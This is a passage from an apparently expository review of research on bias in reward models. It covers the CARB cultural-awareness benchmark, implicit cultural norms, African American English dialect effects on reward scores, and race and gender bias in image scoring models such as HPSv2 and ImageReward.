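| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 5.5 points | 91.6 | 84.9 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 3.1 points | 81.8 | 73.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

The gap between groups fell by more than 40% for both reward models, but the Llama model lost an average of 8.6 points on the four general tests. Some of the narrowing may come from worse predictions for everyone, because a reward model that scored answers at random would agree with every group about half the time and have almost no gap. Worse predictions don't explain all of it, since Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some poorly matched groups and could fall slightly for well-matched ones. They also chose the best $\lambda$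 using the test data, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new data.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model's original training. One of its definitions of fairness, demographic parity, requires the expected preference probabilities to be equal across groups.

FaRM treats any large difference between the paired answers as a bias to remove. If one of two stories were thin and the other well written, training would teach the reward model to ignore that difference in quality. To use FaRM for regional content, developers would first have to show that the paired texts were equally good. This is easier with the same text in two dialects than with two different stories. Questions about a culture that have a known right answer avoid the problem.

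## CARB: can reward models recognise the culturally right answer?

Cultural questions with known right answers can show whether a reward model lacks the knowledge to judge a text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 such questions, each with one right response and three wrong ones. A reward model passes a question if it scores the right response highest, so random scores would pass 25% of the time.

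In one example, the prompt is a question in Chinese about which festivals Chinese people often celebrate. The right response names the Chinese New Year, and two of the wrong ones name Thanksgiving and the Feast of Sacrifice, a Muslim festival. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a pass with a score of 0.8 for the right response and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the others. A score of 0.51 would also pass, because the right response only has to score highest. It is hard to write a wrong answer about a whole country. Millions of Muslims in China celebrate the Feast of Sacrifice, so that response is wrong only as a description of the majority.

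### Writing the questions and responses

The ten cultures correspond to ten languages. English covers the United States and Britain, Spanish covers Spain and Mexico, and Arabic covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. The other seven languages are Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. The list leaves out South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

| Domain | Questions | Main source | Example |
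|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Collections of statements about customs | Whether tipping is polite in China |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey | How far a Japanese person agrees that technology improves life |
| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of toxic text | Replying to an abusive Spanish comment about an arrest |
| Linguistics | 2,000 | Idioms and proverbs | Translating a passage so that it uses the matching Russian proverb |

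GPT-4o turned the statements about customs into questions and translated the English material. Three students then corrected the results using web searches. Zhang and colleagues dropped any question that two older, weaker chatbots both got right, so the remaining questions are harder than a random sample.

Strong language models wrote the right responses to the knowledge and values questions using the correct reference text. To get the wrong responses, Zhang and colleagues gave three models from a pool of 24 a text on a similar topic from another culture. A model asked about China might receive notes on American or Mexican customs. In the tipping question, the reference text describes tipping in China as derogatory because a superior does it to an inferior. Two of the wrong responses present tipping there as a sign of respect.

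This method gives each question a clear target. However, the right response may also be better written, because it always comes from a strong model, while the wrong ones come from both strong and weak models. Length is little help in telling them apart, since right and wrong responses are about equally long.

Three annotators checked 200 questions for each culture. The main text reports agreement above 80%, but the appendix gives 72.5% on whether the right responses were appropriate and 81.1% on whether the wrong ones were incorrect. For GPT-4's judgements of the whole benchmark, the figures are 65.1% and 84.8%. The annotators were students who read the source texts to learn about each culture and relied partly on machine translation, so many of them were probably not judging their own culture. Some of the answers may be disputable, so a reward model that fails those questions is not necessarily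 wrong.

### Which models did best

| Model | Type | Average | German | Chinese | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | LLM judge | 76.5% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 75.9% | 85.3% | 78.3% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 74.7% | 84.5% | 80.7% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLM judge | 74.5% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, first version | Classifier | 73.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% | 75.9% | 67.6% |
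| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 | Classifier | 72.3% | 77.8% | 71.8% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| INF-ORM 70B | Classifier | 71.0% | 75.3% | 71.9% | 77.5% | 66.9% |

The best classifier-based reward model came fifth, and seven of the top ten were general chatbots acting as LLM judges. Version 0.2 of the Skywork model, which NoveltyBench uses for its quality scores, was close behind the first version.

The comparison favours the judges, though. They were instructed to look for cultural awareness and saw all four responses side by side, while the classifiers scored each response separately without that instruction. Qwen3 235B also translated some of the right responses, and a judge may score its own wording higher.

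A pass rate of 73% may look low next to the roughly 90% that good reward models score on tests with two responses. *M-RewardBench* (2024), for example, translates RewardBench into 23 languages and gives one better and one worse response to each prompt. It found a significant gap between scores in English and in the other languages. The first Skywork model scored 90.1% on M-RewardBench's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions and 72.6% on CARB's questions in the same languages.

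Most of that difference comes from the number of options. If the Bradley-Terry formula extends to four responses and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, a right response with a lead of $d$ wins with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+3}$$

A pass rate of 72.6% implies a lead of about 2.1, at which the right response would beat a single wrong one in 89% of comparisons. By this rough measure, the Skywork model did about as well on cultural questions as on translated general ones.

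Doing well on CARB is also a different skill from judging creative writing. RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B, the generative reward model that agreed best with trained annotators on WritingPreferenceBench, passed only 54.6% of CARB's questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The larger Skywork model did no better than chance on English creative writing but passed 72.6% of the same CARB questions. A benchmark that scores regional stories needs a judge with both skills.

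### Differences between domains and languages

Safety was the easiest domain, with most scores around 80%. Values were the hardest, and the results varied considerably from one culture to another.

The Japanese question about technology helps explain why values are difficult. The survey's answer for Japan, based on 1,353 people, is 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the right response is written from the viewpoint of a Japanese person who mostly agrees with the statement. In the wrong responses, the speakers complain about smartphones, processed food and loneliness, and two of them rate the statement 1. Some Japanese people surely hold that view, but the question tests whether a reward model can recognise the typical answer in Japan, so a model that scored both opinions equally would fail.

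On language questions in English, the classifiers beat the LLM judges. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the responses, which they argue classifiers detect better because their training compares responses in pairs. For example, one prompt asks how to turn down a colleague's invitation politely. The right response ends by saying that the speaker would love to join another time, while a wrong one suggests that "maybe" the speaker can join next time. But the second reply doesn't seem culturally wrong, so the classifiers' scores may simply reflect the same stylistic preference as the benchmark's labels.

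Arabic had the lowest scores. The best model passed 70.4% of the Arabic questions and 85.3% of the German ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward models do better in languages with more training data, but their results fit this explanation only loosely. They class Arabic as a high-resource language and Thai and Vietnamese as medium-resource, yet the average pass rate was 59.9% for Arabic, 64.0% for Thai and 63.6% for Vietnamese.

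The mix of questions may account for part of the gap. Qwen3 235B had its three lowest pass rates in Arabic, English and Spanish, where 39% of the questions are about values, compared with 24% in the other languages. Suppose a reward model passes 60% of values questions and 80% of all others, and each question counts equally. It would average 75% in German and 72% in Arabic, despite doing equally well in both languages on each type of question. This effect is too small to explain a gap of 13 to 16 points, but comparisons between languages should use the results for each domain separately.

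### Changing facts, labels and wording

A reward model could get many of these questions right by relying on surface features, such as whether a response mentions the right country. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 knowledge questions from each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and altered the correct responses in four ways.

| Change | Example | Intended effect on the score |
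|---|---|---|
| Cultural fact | Chinese people value individualism instead of collectivism | Large |
| Cultural label | "Chinese people" becomes "people" | Small |
| Language | A Chinese response becomes a Spanish one | Small |
| Wording | The same content in other words | Small |

The experiment covered five classifiers and five chatbots. Each chatbot's score was the probability it assigned to the response, which correlates at 0.69 with its actual verdicts on knowledge questions. The scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best of the five classifiers, and from the two best chatbots shifted strongly when the fact was changed and much less with the other changes. The weaker models showed the opposite pattern.

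Some reactions to surface changes are reasonable. A statement about "people" answers a question about China less clearly, and most users who write in Chinese do not want a reply in Spanish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points. Rewording, which had the smallest effect, is the fairest control because it should make no difference to any reader.

One of CARB's changed "facts", that Chinese people value collectivism, is a generalisation about more than a billion people, and many of them would dispute it. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 culture benchmarks and argues that many benchmarks treat culture as static facts or uniform values. A reward model that relied too heavily on such generalisations might give a low score to a good story about a woman in Shanghai who puts her career before her family, yet CARB would count that reliance as cultural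 awareness.

### The same answer in another language

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the five classifiers' scores depend on the language of a response. They took 100 knowledge questions per language, translated the responses into the other languages and scored them against the original question. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the translation's score and the original's, the consistency is

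$$e^{-k|\Delta|}$$

where $k$ sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows. Identical scores give 1. With $k=1$, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.90 and a difference of 2 gives 0.14.

The better reward models were more consistent overall, but none was consistent in every language. The Skywork model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, did best with Chinese questions. Two others, built on Llama and Gemma, leaned towards English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the base models' training text. That would fit other evidence that reward models inherit biases from their base models, but this experiment did not isolate the cause.

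Reward models score on different scales, so comparisons between them need care here. Unless $k$ accounts for the spread of each model's scores, a high value may reflect a narrow scale.

### Does CARB predict performance in use?

A useful benchmark should predict which reward models will be best at choosing responses and training chatbots. Zhang and colleagues first tested best-of-N selection, having 20 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from four chatbots on three tests of cultural and regional knowledge. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' ranks on CARB and on these tests ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 and averaged 0.66. For M-RewardBench, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 and averaged 0.27.

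An inconsistency in the published tables exaggerates this difference. Both comparisons should use the same ranks for the quality of the chosen responses, since that quality does not depend on the benchmark, but the ranks differ. For example, with Gemma 2 9B on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks second in the CARB table and twelfth in the M-RewardBench table. Recalculating the M-RewardBench correlations with the ranks from the CARB table raises their average from 0.27 to 0.49. CARB still does better, but by less than half the original margin.

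In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' results on two cultural tests ($r^2 > 0.6$), while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. The M-RewardBench figure is this low largely because of one reward model, which scored 31% on that benchmark. Guessing would give 50%, so the score suggests a fault in the scoring. Without that model, $r^2$ for M-RewardBench rises to about 0.35 on one test and 0.23 on the other.

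CARB therefore seems to be the better guide to cultural performance, which is unsurprising because its questions are about culture. A translated benchmark can test how well a reward model handles Arabic, but not its knowledge of Jordan. The tests used here also resemble CARB, since they mostly cover cultural or regional knowledge. They provide no evidence about stories or other creative writing.

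### Penalties that CARB cannot detect

All four responses to a CARB question are meant to answer for the same culture, and nearly all are in the same language, so a uniform penalty for that culture or language cancels out. Suppose a reward model gives the right response to a question about Vietnam a score of 5 and the other three scores of 3, 2 and 1. If it took three points off every text about Vietnam, the scores would be 2, 0, −1 and −2, and the right response would still score highest. In a benchmark that compares average scores across prompts, the same penalty could change which chatbot ranks first.

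CARB can also detect a preference for customs from a more familiar culture. The wrong responses about China may describe American habits, and a reward model that has learned only those habits might choose them. It would probably also misjudge a story in which a Chinese waiter takes offence at a tip. The published results do not separate errors by the culture the wrong answer came from, but one could do this by counting how often reward models choose the American option over equally wrong options from elsewhere.

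### Norms that the question leaves unstated

CARB's questions ask about customs directly, while a story or a request for advice usually leaves them implicit. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) introduced NormCompass, a test of such implicit cases. Each of its 222 questions describes an everyday situation and asks what someone should do, without stating the relevant norm. The dataset behind it covers 19 cultures, including India and South Africa. GPT-5.6 Sol scores each answer from 1 to 5, using the norm as a reference.

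Yuan and colleagues used several reward models to pick the best of 8 or 16 answers from the same chatbot. They repeated this on CultureForest, an existing benchmark that checks each answer against three cultural norms.

| Method of choosing | NormCompass, 16 answers | CultureForest, 8 answers | CultureForest, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.75 | 55.4 | 54.5 |
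| Skywork Gemma 27B | 3.79 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 3.83 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| CRISP 0.6B | 3.87 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| CRISP 4B | 3.92 | 59.5 | 60.2 |

On NormCompass, most general reward models picked slightly better answers than random choice would. On CultureForest, all seven did worse than random, and each did worse with 16 answers than with eight. Choosing from more answers normally helps, so this suggests that the models consistently reward the wrong features. The gap was small, however, and depended on which chatbot wrote the answers. With eight answers from Qwen3 8B, all seven beat random choice.

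The two CRISP models are classifier-based reward models that Yuan and colleagues trained on answers to similar situations. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores determined which training answers counted as better. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is also the judge for NormCompass, the CRISP models' lead there partly reflects how well they learned to match its scores. Their lead on CultureForest, which has a different checker, is stronger evidence that they can recognise the culturally right answer. Two people also rated 100 answers. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and their agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.73.

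Training Qwen3 4B with a general Skywork reward model amplified the problem on CultureForest, where Yuan and colleagues found that its score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. When the larger CRISP model supplied the rewards instead, the score rose from 56.2 to 57.6. The Skywork training still improved Qwen3 4B's results on NormCompass and on a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge, so it did not simply erase the chatbot's cultural knowledge. The cause of the drop is unclear.

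In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three answers of similar length and style to each of 100 situations: one that followed the cultural norm, one that was polite but vague, and one that broke the norm. Yuan and colleagues kept the 71 sets in which GPT-5.6 Sol's own scores ranked the answers in that order. General reward models could do well at choosing the right answer over the vague one but were considerably less reliable at choosing it over the one that broke the norm. They may reward definite, courteous advice whether or not it suits the culture.

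In one case, colleagues in a German office give someone a farewell present. The norm there is to open it in front of them, but general reward models preferred the answer that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. German had the highest score of any language on CARB, so a reward model can do well on direct questions about a culture and still misjudge a case where the norm is implicit.

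## African American English: lower scores, or unstable ones?

Rewriting a text in another dialect changes its form but should preserve its content, so the two versions are a closer matched pair than two stories set in different countries. Researchers have mostly done this with African American English, which over 30 million people speak, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The dialect has its own consistent grammar. For example, speakers can leave out "is", use "be" for habitual actions ("She be working late") and add a second negative for emphasis.

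### Rewriting RewardBench by rule

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models with 1.7 to 19.3 billion parameters. Twelve are classifiers. The other five are chatbots trained directly on preference pairs, and their scores are only implicit.

Mire and colleagues took their test material from RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse response. They used GPT-4o to remove items that contained code, because changing a programming keyword could break the program, and 1,843 items remained. They then converted every prompt and response into African American English with two sets of ten rules. VALUE changes the grammar, and PhonATe changes the spelling to match the dialect's pronunciation.

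All 17 reward models picked the better response less often after the conversion to African American English. Accuracy fell by four points on average and by seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. A constant penalty on the dialect can't explain this, because both responses to each prompt were in the same dialect.

Every model also scored the rewritten responses lower than the originals, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. This penalty and the loss of accuracy seem to be separate problems. RM-Mistral 7B had the largest penalty but lost only two points of accuracy, while BTRM Qwen2 7B had one of the smaller penalties and lost seven.

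The results were very different for 2,365 human-written pairs. Of these, 2,019 pair a tweet in African American English with a human translation into standard English, and 346 come from other online sources and transcribed speech. Nine reward models scored the African American English texts significantly higher, six scored the standard English texts significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

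| Reward model | Type | Change in accuracy, in points | Gap on rewritten responses | Gap on human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | Classifier | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | Classifier | −4 | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| FsfairX Llama 3 8B | Classifier | −2 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| OffsetBias Llama 3 8B | Classifier | −5 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | Classifier | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
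| Tulu 2 7B | Trained directly on pairs | −5 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Trained directly on pairs | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Average of all 17 | | −4 | 0.68 | −0.07 |

A positive gap means the standard version scored higher. The three largest gaps in favour of African American English come from chatbots trained directly on preference pairs. Of the 12 classifiers, five significantly favoured African American English and five significantly favoured the standard version.

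FsfairX and OffsetBias have the same listed public training datasets, except that OffsetBias adds the pairs Park and colleagues built to reduce other biases. OffsetBias was five points more accurate than FsfairX on standard English but only two points more accurate on the rewritten text. It also favoured standard English more strongly on the human-written pairs. Training that improves a reward model overall can therefore widen the difference in how it treats the dialects, though this is only one comparison.

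### Problems with the test material

Some of the rewritten responses are hard for anyone to read. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", the rules turned the correct response into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which the reward model scored below the wrong answer, "22.5". In other responses, the spelling rules changed "types" to "tops", "manage" to "manned" and "make" to "mac". Such text may score low more because of the garbled words than because of the dialect.

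The conversion rules can introduce more errors into longer responses. Mire and colleagues list eight cases in which a reward model chose correctly in standard English but not after the conversion. In four of them, the worse response is a bare number or a one-line refusal, which the rules barely changed, while the better response is longer and contains more odd spellings. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from the rules adding more errors to the better response, but we can't tell from eight selected failures how often this happened.

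Three speakers of African American English judged each VALUE rule to be at least 91.4% accurate. But if each change had a 91.4% chance of being right and errors were independent, a response with ten changes would be error-free 41% of the time. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 3.01 for naturalness.

Mire and colleagues also used a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles tweets from African American communities. The average score for the better RewardBench responses rose only from 0.06 to 0.10 after the conversion. The human-written African American English texts averaged 0.39, and even their standard versions averaged 0.19. The small rise suggests that the rules made the responses less standard but not much more like the dialect as people write it, though tweets naturally score higher on a measure based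 on tweets.

The human-written pairs have different problems. A tweet does not answer a request, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt. It is unclear what the scores mean without a real prompt. African American English is also common on social media, so it may seem less out of place in a tweet than in a chatbot's explanation of identity theft.

Which version was written first could also matter. In the human-written pairs, the African American English tweet is the original and the standard version is a paraphrase, whereas in RewardBench the standard text is the original. A reward model that always scored originals above paraphrases would favour African American English on the tweets and standard English on RewardBench, without responding to dialect.

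The contrast between the two datasets suggests that much of the penalty on RewardBench comes from the rewriting. It can't prove this, because the datasets differ in genre, prompts and order of writing as well as in who produced the second version. A better test would use ordinary prompts with responses written by speakers of the dialect, as Mire and colleagues recommend for future work.

Rule-based rewriting does not always exaggerate the effect of dialect. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 reasoning problems with human-written versions in African American English. The human-written versions lowered language models' performance more than rule-based changes did. But solving a problem depends mainly on understanding it, while a reward model may also react to how a text looks, so Mire and colleagues'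 respellings could affect reward scores much more than problem-solving.

Rule-based tools also have practical advantages, since they can produce thousands of pairs cheaply and show exactly which features changed. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends purpose-built tools such as Multi-VALUE, which succeeded VALUE and draws on a database of 235 linguistic features in 51 dialects of English. Speakers of several dialects checked whether Multi-VALUE's output was grammatical. But a grammatical sentence can still be one that nobody would write, so auditors also need a sample of human-written pairs.

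### The same answer to a question in two dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) changed the dialect of the prompt and kept the response the same. It used about 1,200 problems in algorithms, mathematics, logic and planning from a corrected version of ReDial. Ten reward models scored the correct answer to each problem twice, once after the standard version of the question and once after the African American English version.

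In the table, a positive average means the answer scored higher after the standard question. The last column gives the approximate standard deviation of the gaps on individual problems, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Reward model | Average gap | Significant? | Spread of individual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 3B | −0.03 | No | 1.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | +0.32 | Yes | 1.5 |
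| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.22 | Yes | 2.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.48 | Yes | 1.2 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, first version | −0.03 | No | 3.4 |
| QRM Llama 8B | +0.01 | Yes | 0.1 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.07 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from base model | +0.41 | Yes | 1.2 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from instruction-tuned model | −0.19 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Ai2 Llama 70B | +0.03 | Yes | 0.5 |

Eight reward models had a significant gap, but five favoured the standard questions and three favoured the African American English ones. Of the two 8-billion-parameter models from Ai2, a research institute, the one built on the base version of Llama favoured standard questions by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English by 0.19. The underlying language models may explain the difference, but the evidence is a single pair of models.

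The direction also depended on the task. Averaged over the ten reward models, answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher after standard questions. The gap was 0.04 for mathematics (not significant), −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. Yang reports that every reward model switched direction between tasks. These effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and reward models with wide scales influence the averages most.

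The two versions of a question are different prompts and their scores may not share a common scale, so we can't read these gaps as preferences between dialects. Yang also did not score the same answers after ordinary rewordings of the question in standard English, so we can't tell how much of the instability is specific to dialect and how much would appear after any rewording.

### Dialect words and familiar wording

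A dialect penalty could arise simply because reward models lower the score whenever a dialect word appears. To test this, Yang collected tokens that occurred only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and tokens that occurred only in the standard versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models scored each token as an answer to Christian and colleagues' question about the greatest thing ever.

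In a test that included five dialects, the dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average than the standard ones. This is evidence against a fixed penalty on dialect words, but only weak evidence that reward models favor them, because "calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect. The result also varied by dialect. The first Skywork Gemma 27B model scored tokens found only in African American English 1.04 points above the standard ones, but tokens found only in Indian English 2.15 points below.

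Familiarity bias does not explain the results well either. Yang measured how well language models predict the same collection of tweets that makes up most of Mire and colleagues' human-written pairs. The African American English version was harder to predict in 92% of pairs, and the typical difference was about 1.06 nats per token. If predictability carries the weight of 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues estimated from helpfulness ratings, the standard version should win about 65% of comparisons. Yet most of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested did not favour it. That weight came from chatbot responses and may not apply to tweets, but the mismatch shows that one can't infer a reward model's scores from a text's predictability alone.

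### Why a constant does not correct the scores

In Yang's results, the score gap between African American English and standard English changes direction by task, so a benchmark could not correct it by adding a fixed amount to every dialect score. Across the four tasks, answers scored 0.06 higher on average after questions in standard English. Adding 0.06 to every score after a dialect question would reduce the gap for algorithm problems from 0.43 to 0.37. But it would widen the gap for logic from 0.08 to 0.14 and for planning from 0.14 to 0.20, because answers to dialect questions already scored higher on those tasks.

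A separate constant for each task would correct these averages but not the differences between problems within a task. It would also require new matched pairs for every kind of prompt in the benchmark. None of Yang's four tasks involves creative writing, so they can't be used to correct a story's score.

A model's scores can depend on dialect even when its average gap is near zero. The first Skywork Gemma 27B model had an average gap of only −0.03, but its gaps on individual problems had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Many answers must have scored considerably higher after the standard question and many others considerably lower.

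Scores can also differ more in one part of a scale than in another. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined language models that rated tweets for personal traits from 1 to 5. For positive traits, African American English tweets received more scores of 1 to 3 and fewer of 4 or 5 than standard English tweets, with large differences at some scores and small ones at others. With such a pattern, a filter that kept only texts scoring at least 4 could exclude far more dialect texts than the difference in average scores suggests.

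The consequences depend on whether African American English is in the prompt or the response. When several chatbots answer the same questions, a score shift that depends only on the question changes all their scores equally and does not affect their ranking. It would still mislead someone who used average scores to check whether a chatbot serves speakers of both dialects equally well. A penalty on responses, which Mire and colleagues found on RewardBench, matters more for rankings because it lowers the score of a chatbot that answers in the dialect.

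### Should a chatbot answer in the user's dialect?

In their third experiment, Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to responses in the same dialect as the prompt. They compared standard English responses with versions rewritten in African American English, first with the prompt in standard English and then with the prompt in African American English.

All 17 reward models favoured the standard response, whether the prompt was in standard English or in dialect. The gap in scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations for standard prompts and from 0.34 to 0.85 for dialect prompts, with averages of 0.62 and 0.57. Bad spelling in the rewritten responses probably inflated both averages, but it should have much less effect on the difference between them, because the responses were the same for both kinds of prompt. The user's dialect seems to have made little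 difference to the reward models' preference, though the test may understate its influence because the rules for converting prompts to dialect left some short ones unchanged.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found a similar tendency in six language models, using real tweets. Each tweet's opening had two possible continuations, the original and a standard English version written by Google's Gemini. All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation, even after a dialect opening. When asked to choose, Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 59.9% of the time. Gemma 3 picked the dialect one 63.4% of the time in the main test but 42.9% on a held-out part of the data. Text written by a language model may also be easier for other language models to predict, which would raise the probability of the standard versions.

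Whether this tendency is a fault depends partly on what speakers of the dialect want. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a language model should use in seven situations. The options included always using one variety, detecting the user's dialect automatically and letting the user choose. More participants wanted standard English or a choice than wanted African American English every time. Participants favoured standard English for email and were more open to automatic detection for text messages.

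A chatbot can also use the dialect badly. Another 228 Black Americans judged continuations written by people and by language models, rating how much each sounded like mockery on a scale from −2 to 2. Llama 3's continuations of tweets scored 0.14, compared with −0.79 for the original human text. Most of the other model-written continuations did not differ significantly from human text on this measure.

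In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 university students who regularly use African American English to rate chatbot conversations. The students rated the standard text chatbot highest on every quality, including trustworthiness and suitability for its role, and generally rated the chatbots with the strongest dialect lowest. Those chatbots averaged more than three respelled pronunciations per turn, which Finch and colleagues think made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive. A reward model that gave low scores to heavily respelled text might therefore agree with many speakers of the dialect.

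These ratings do not show that chatbots should always use standard English. The students read finished conversations instead of talking to the chatbots, and they may have been accustomed to technology that speaks standard English. Finch and colleagues also tested spoken chatbots with eight raters, who preferred an African American voice reading standard English to a standard American voice.

The right score depends on what it is meant to measure. A score for correctness should not change when an explanation is put into another dialect without changing its meaning. If the score is meant to predict how much a user would like the explanation, it may rightly differ between the two versions, by an amount that varies with the user and the setting. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has no information about which dialect the user wants unless the prompt makes it clear.

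Some prompts call for African American English. A user may ask for it directly, and a user who asks a model to continue a text message written in it probably doesn't want the second half in a different dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found unrequested corrections hurtful. In a story, dialogue in standard English could be a flaw if the characters would normally speak African American English. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang tested such prompts separately, so their results do not show whether reward models detect when a prompt calls for the dialect.

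The accuracy test largely avoids this question, because whether an answer is correct, such as 45 divided by 9 being 5, doesn't depend on the dialect. Repeating the test with responses written by speakers of African American English would show how much of the four-point drop remains without the faulty rewriting.

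## Images: reward models, typical looks and two national rater pools

Reward models for images have much the same uses as those for text. Developers use them to filter training data, fine-tune image generators and pick the best of N pictures, and researchers use the average scores they give to compare generators. But a picture has to include details that a text can leave out. A picture of a doctor shows someone of a particular age, sex and skin colour, even if the prompt mentions none of these.

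In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited six widely used scoring models. The first three of these in the table learned from people's choices.

| Model | Basis of the score |
|---|---|
| PickScore | Choices between images by anonymous users of a web app |
| ImageReward | Annotators' rankings, after rating each image for match to the prompt, realism and harmlessness |
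| HPSv2 | Annotators' rankings, with image quality taking precedence over match to the prompt |
| CLIP | How well the image and the text match, without preference data |
| VQAScore | The probability that a vision model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the text |
| LAION Aesthetics | Estimated beauty of the image, ignoring the prompt |

### Scores for matched images of people

To test whether perceived race and gender affect the scores, Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing collections of AI-generated images. Each collection contains sets of images that keep the scene or pose roughly constant and change the person. CausalFace has only faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in various jobs and settings. The researchers scored the images against prompts such as "A photo of a competent person" or the name of an occupation, and fitted a regression for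 each prompt:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \epsilon$$

If the images in a set were equally good and the score measured only quality, the last three coefficients would be close to zero. Many differed significantly from zero, especially for occupations. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, an average of 27.4 named an occupation. The gaps also followed American employment statistics, with men scoring higher for mostly male jobs and women for mostly female jobs. The exceptions all favored men, who scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs. The effect was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or a background gives the model something besides the face to match with the prompt.

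On average, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". The ranking therefore looks more like a bonus applied regardless of the prompt than an association of White people with positive traits. VQAScore, by contrast, ranked images of White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

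Ranks and significance tests show the direction of a difference, but not how much of the variation in scores race and gender explain. A reward model that always scored one group 0.01 higher would produce a consistent ranking.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also caution that some of their matched images differ in more than race and gender, including earrings, facial hair or small background details. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that HPSv2 tends to favour bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours, so a slight change in lighting could also affect its score. Averaging over many sets removes the effect of such differences if they are random, but not if the image generator usually adds them for one group. The three collections come from different sources and gave similar rankings, so a quirk of one collection is unlikely to explain the results.

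### What happens when a program maximises the score

An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different picture for the same prompt. ReNO keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the noise in 100 small steps to raise the reward score. Abdel Magid and colleagues used it to find out which people the scores favour.

They first searched for noise that made a generator show, for example, an Asian woman for the neutral prompt "photo of a doctor". They repeated this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, then ran ReNO with the same prompts. They classified the people shown before and after ReNO by comparing each image with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

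With HPSv2, 89.2% of the images of non-White people became images of White people, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images of White people nearly always stayed that way. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images of women into images of men.

Some of this drift could come from the generators, but a further test by Abdel Magid and colleagues counts against that explanation. Generators rarely show diverse people when the prompt is neutral, so noise that produces an Asian female doctor is hard to find, and almost any change to it might bring back the generator's default. If so, running ReNO in reverse, to minimise the scores, would also have produced more White people. Instead, images of non-White people mostly kept their classification, and HPSv2 and ImageReward made more of the other images look Black.

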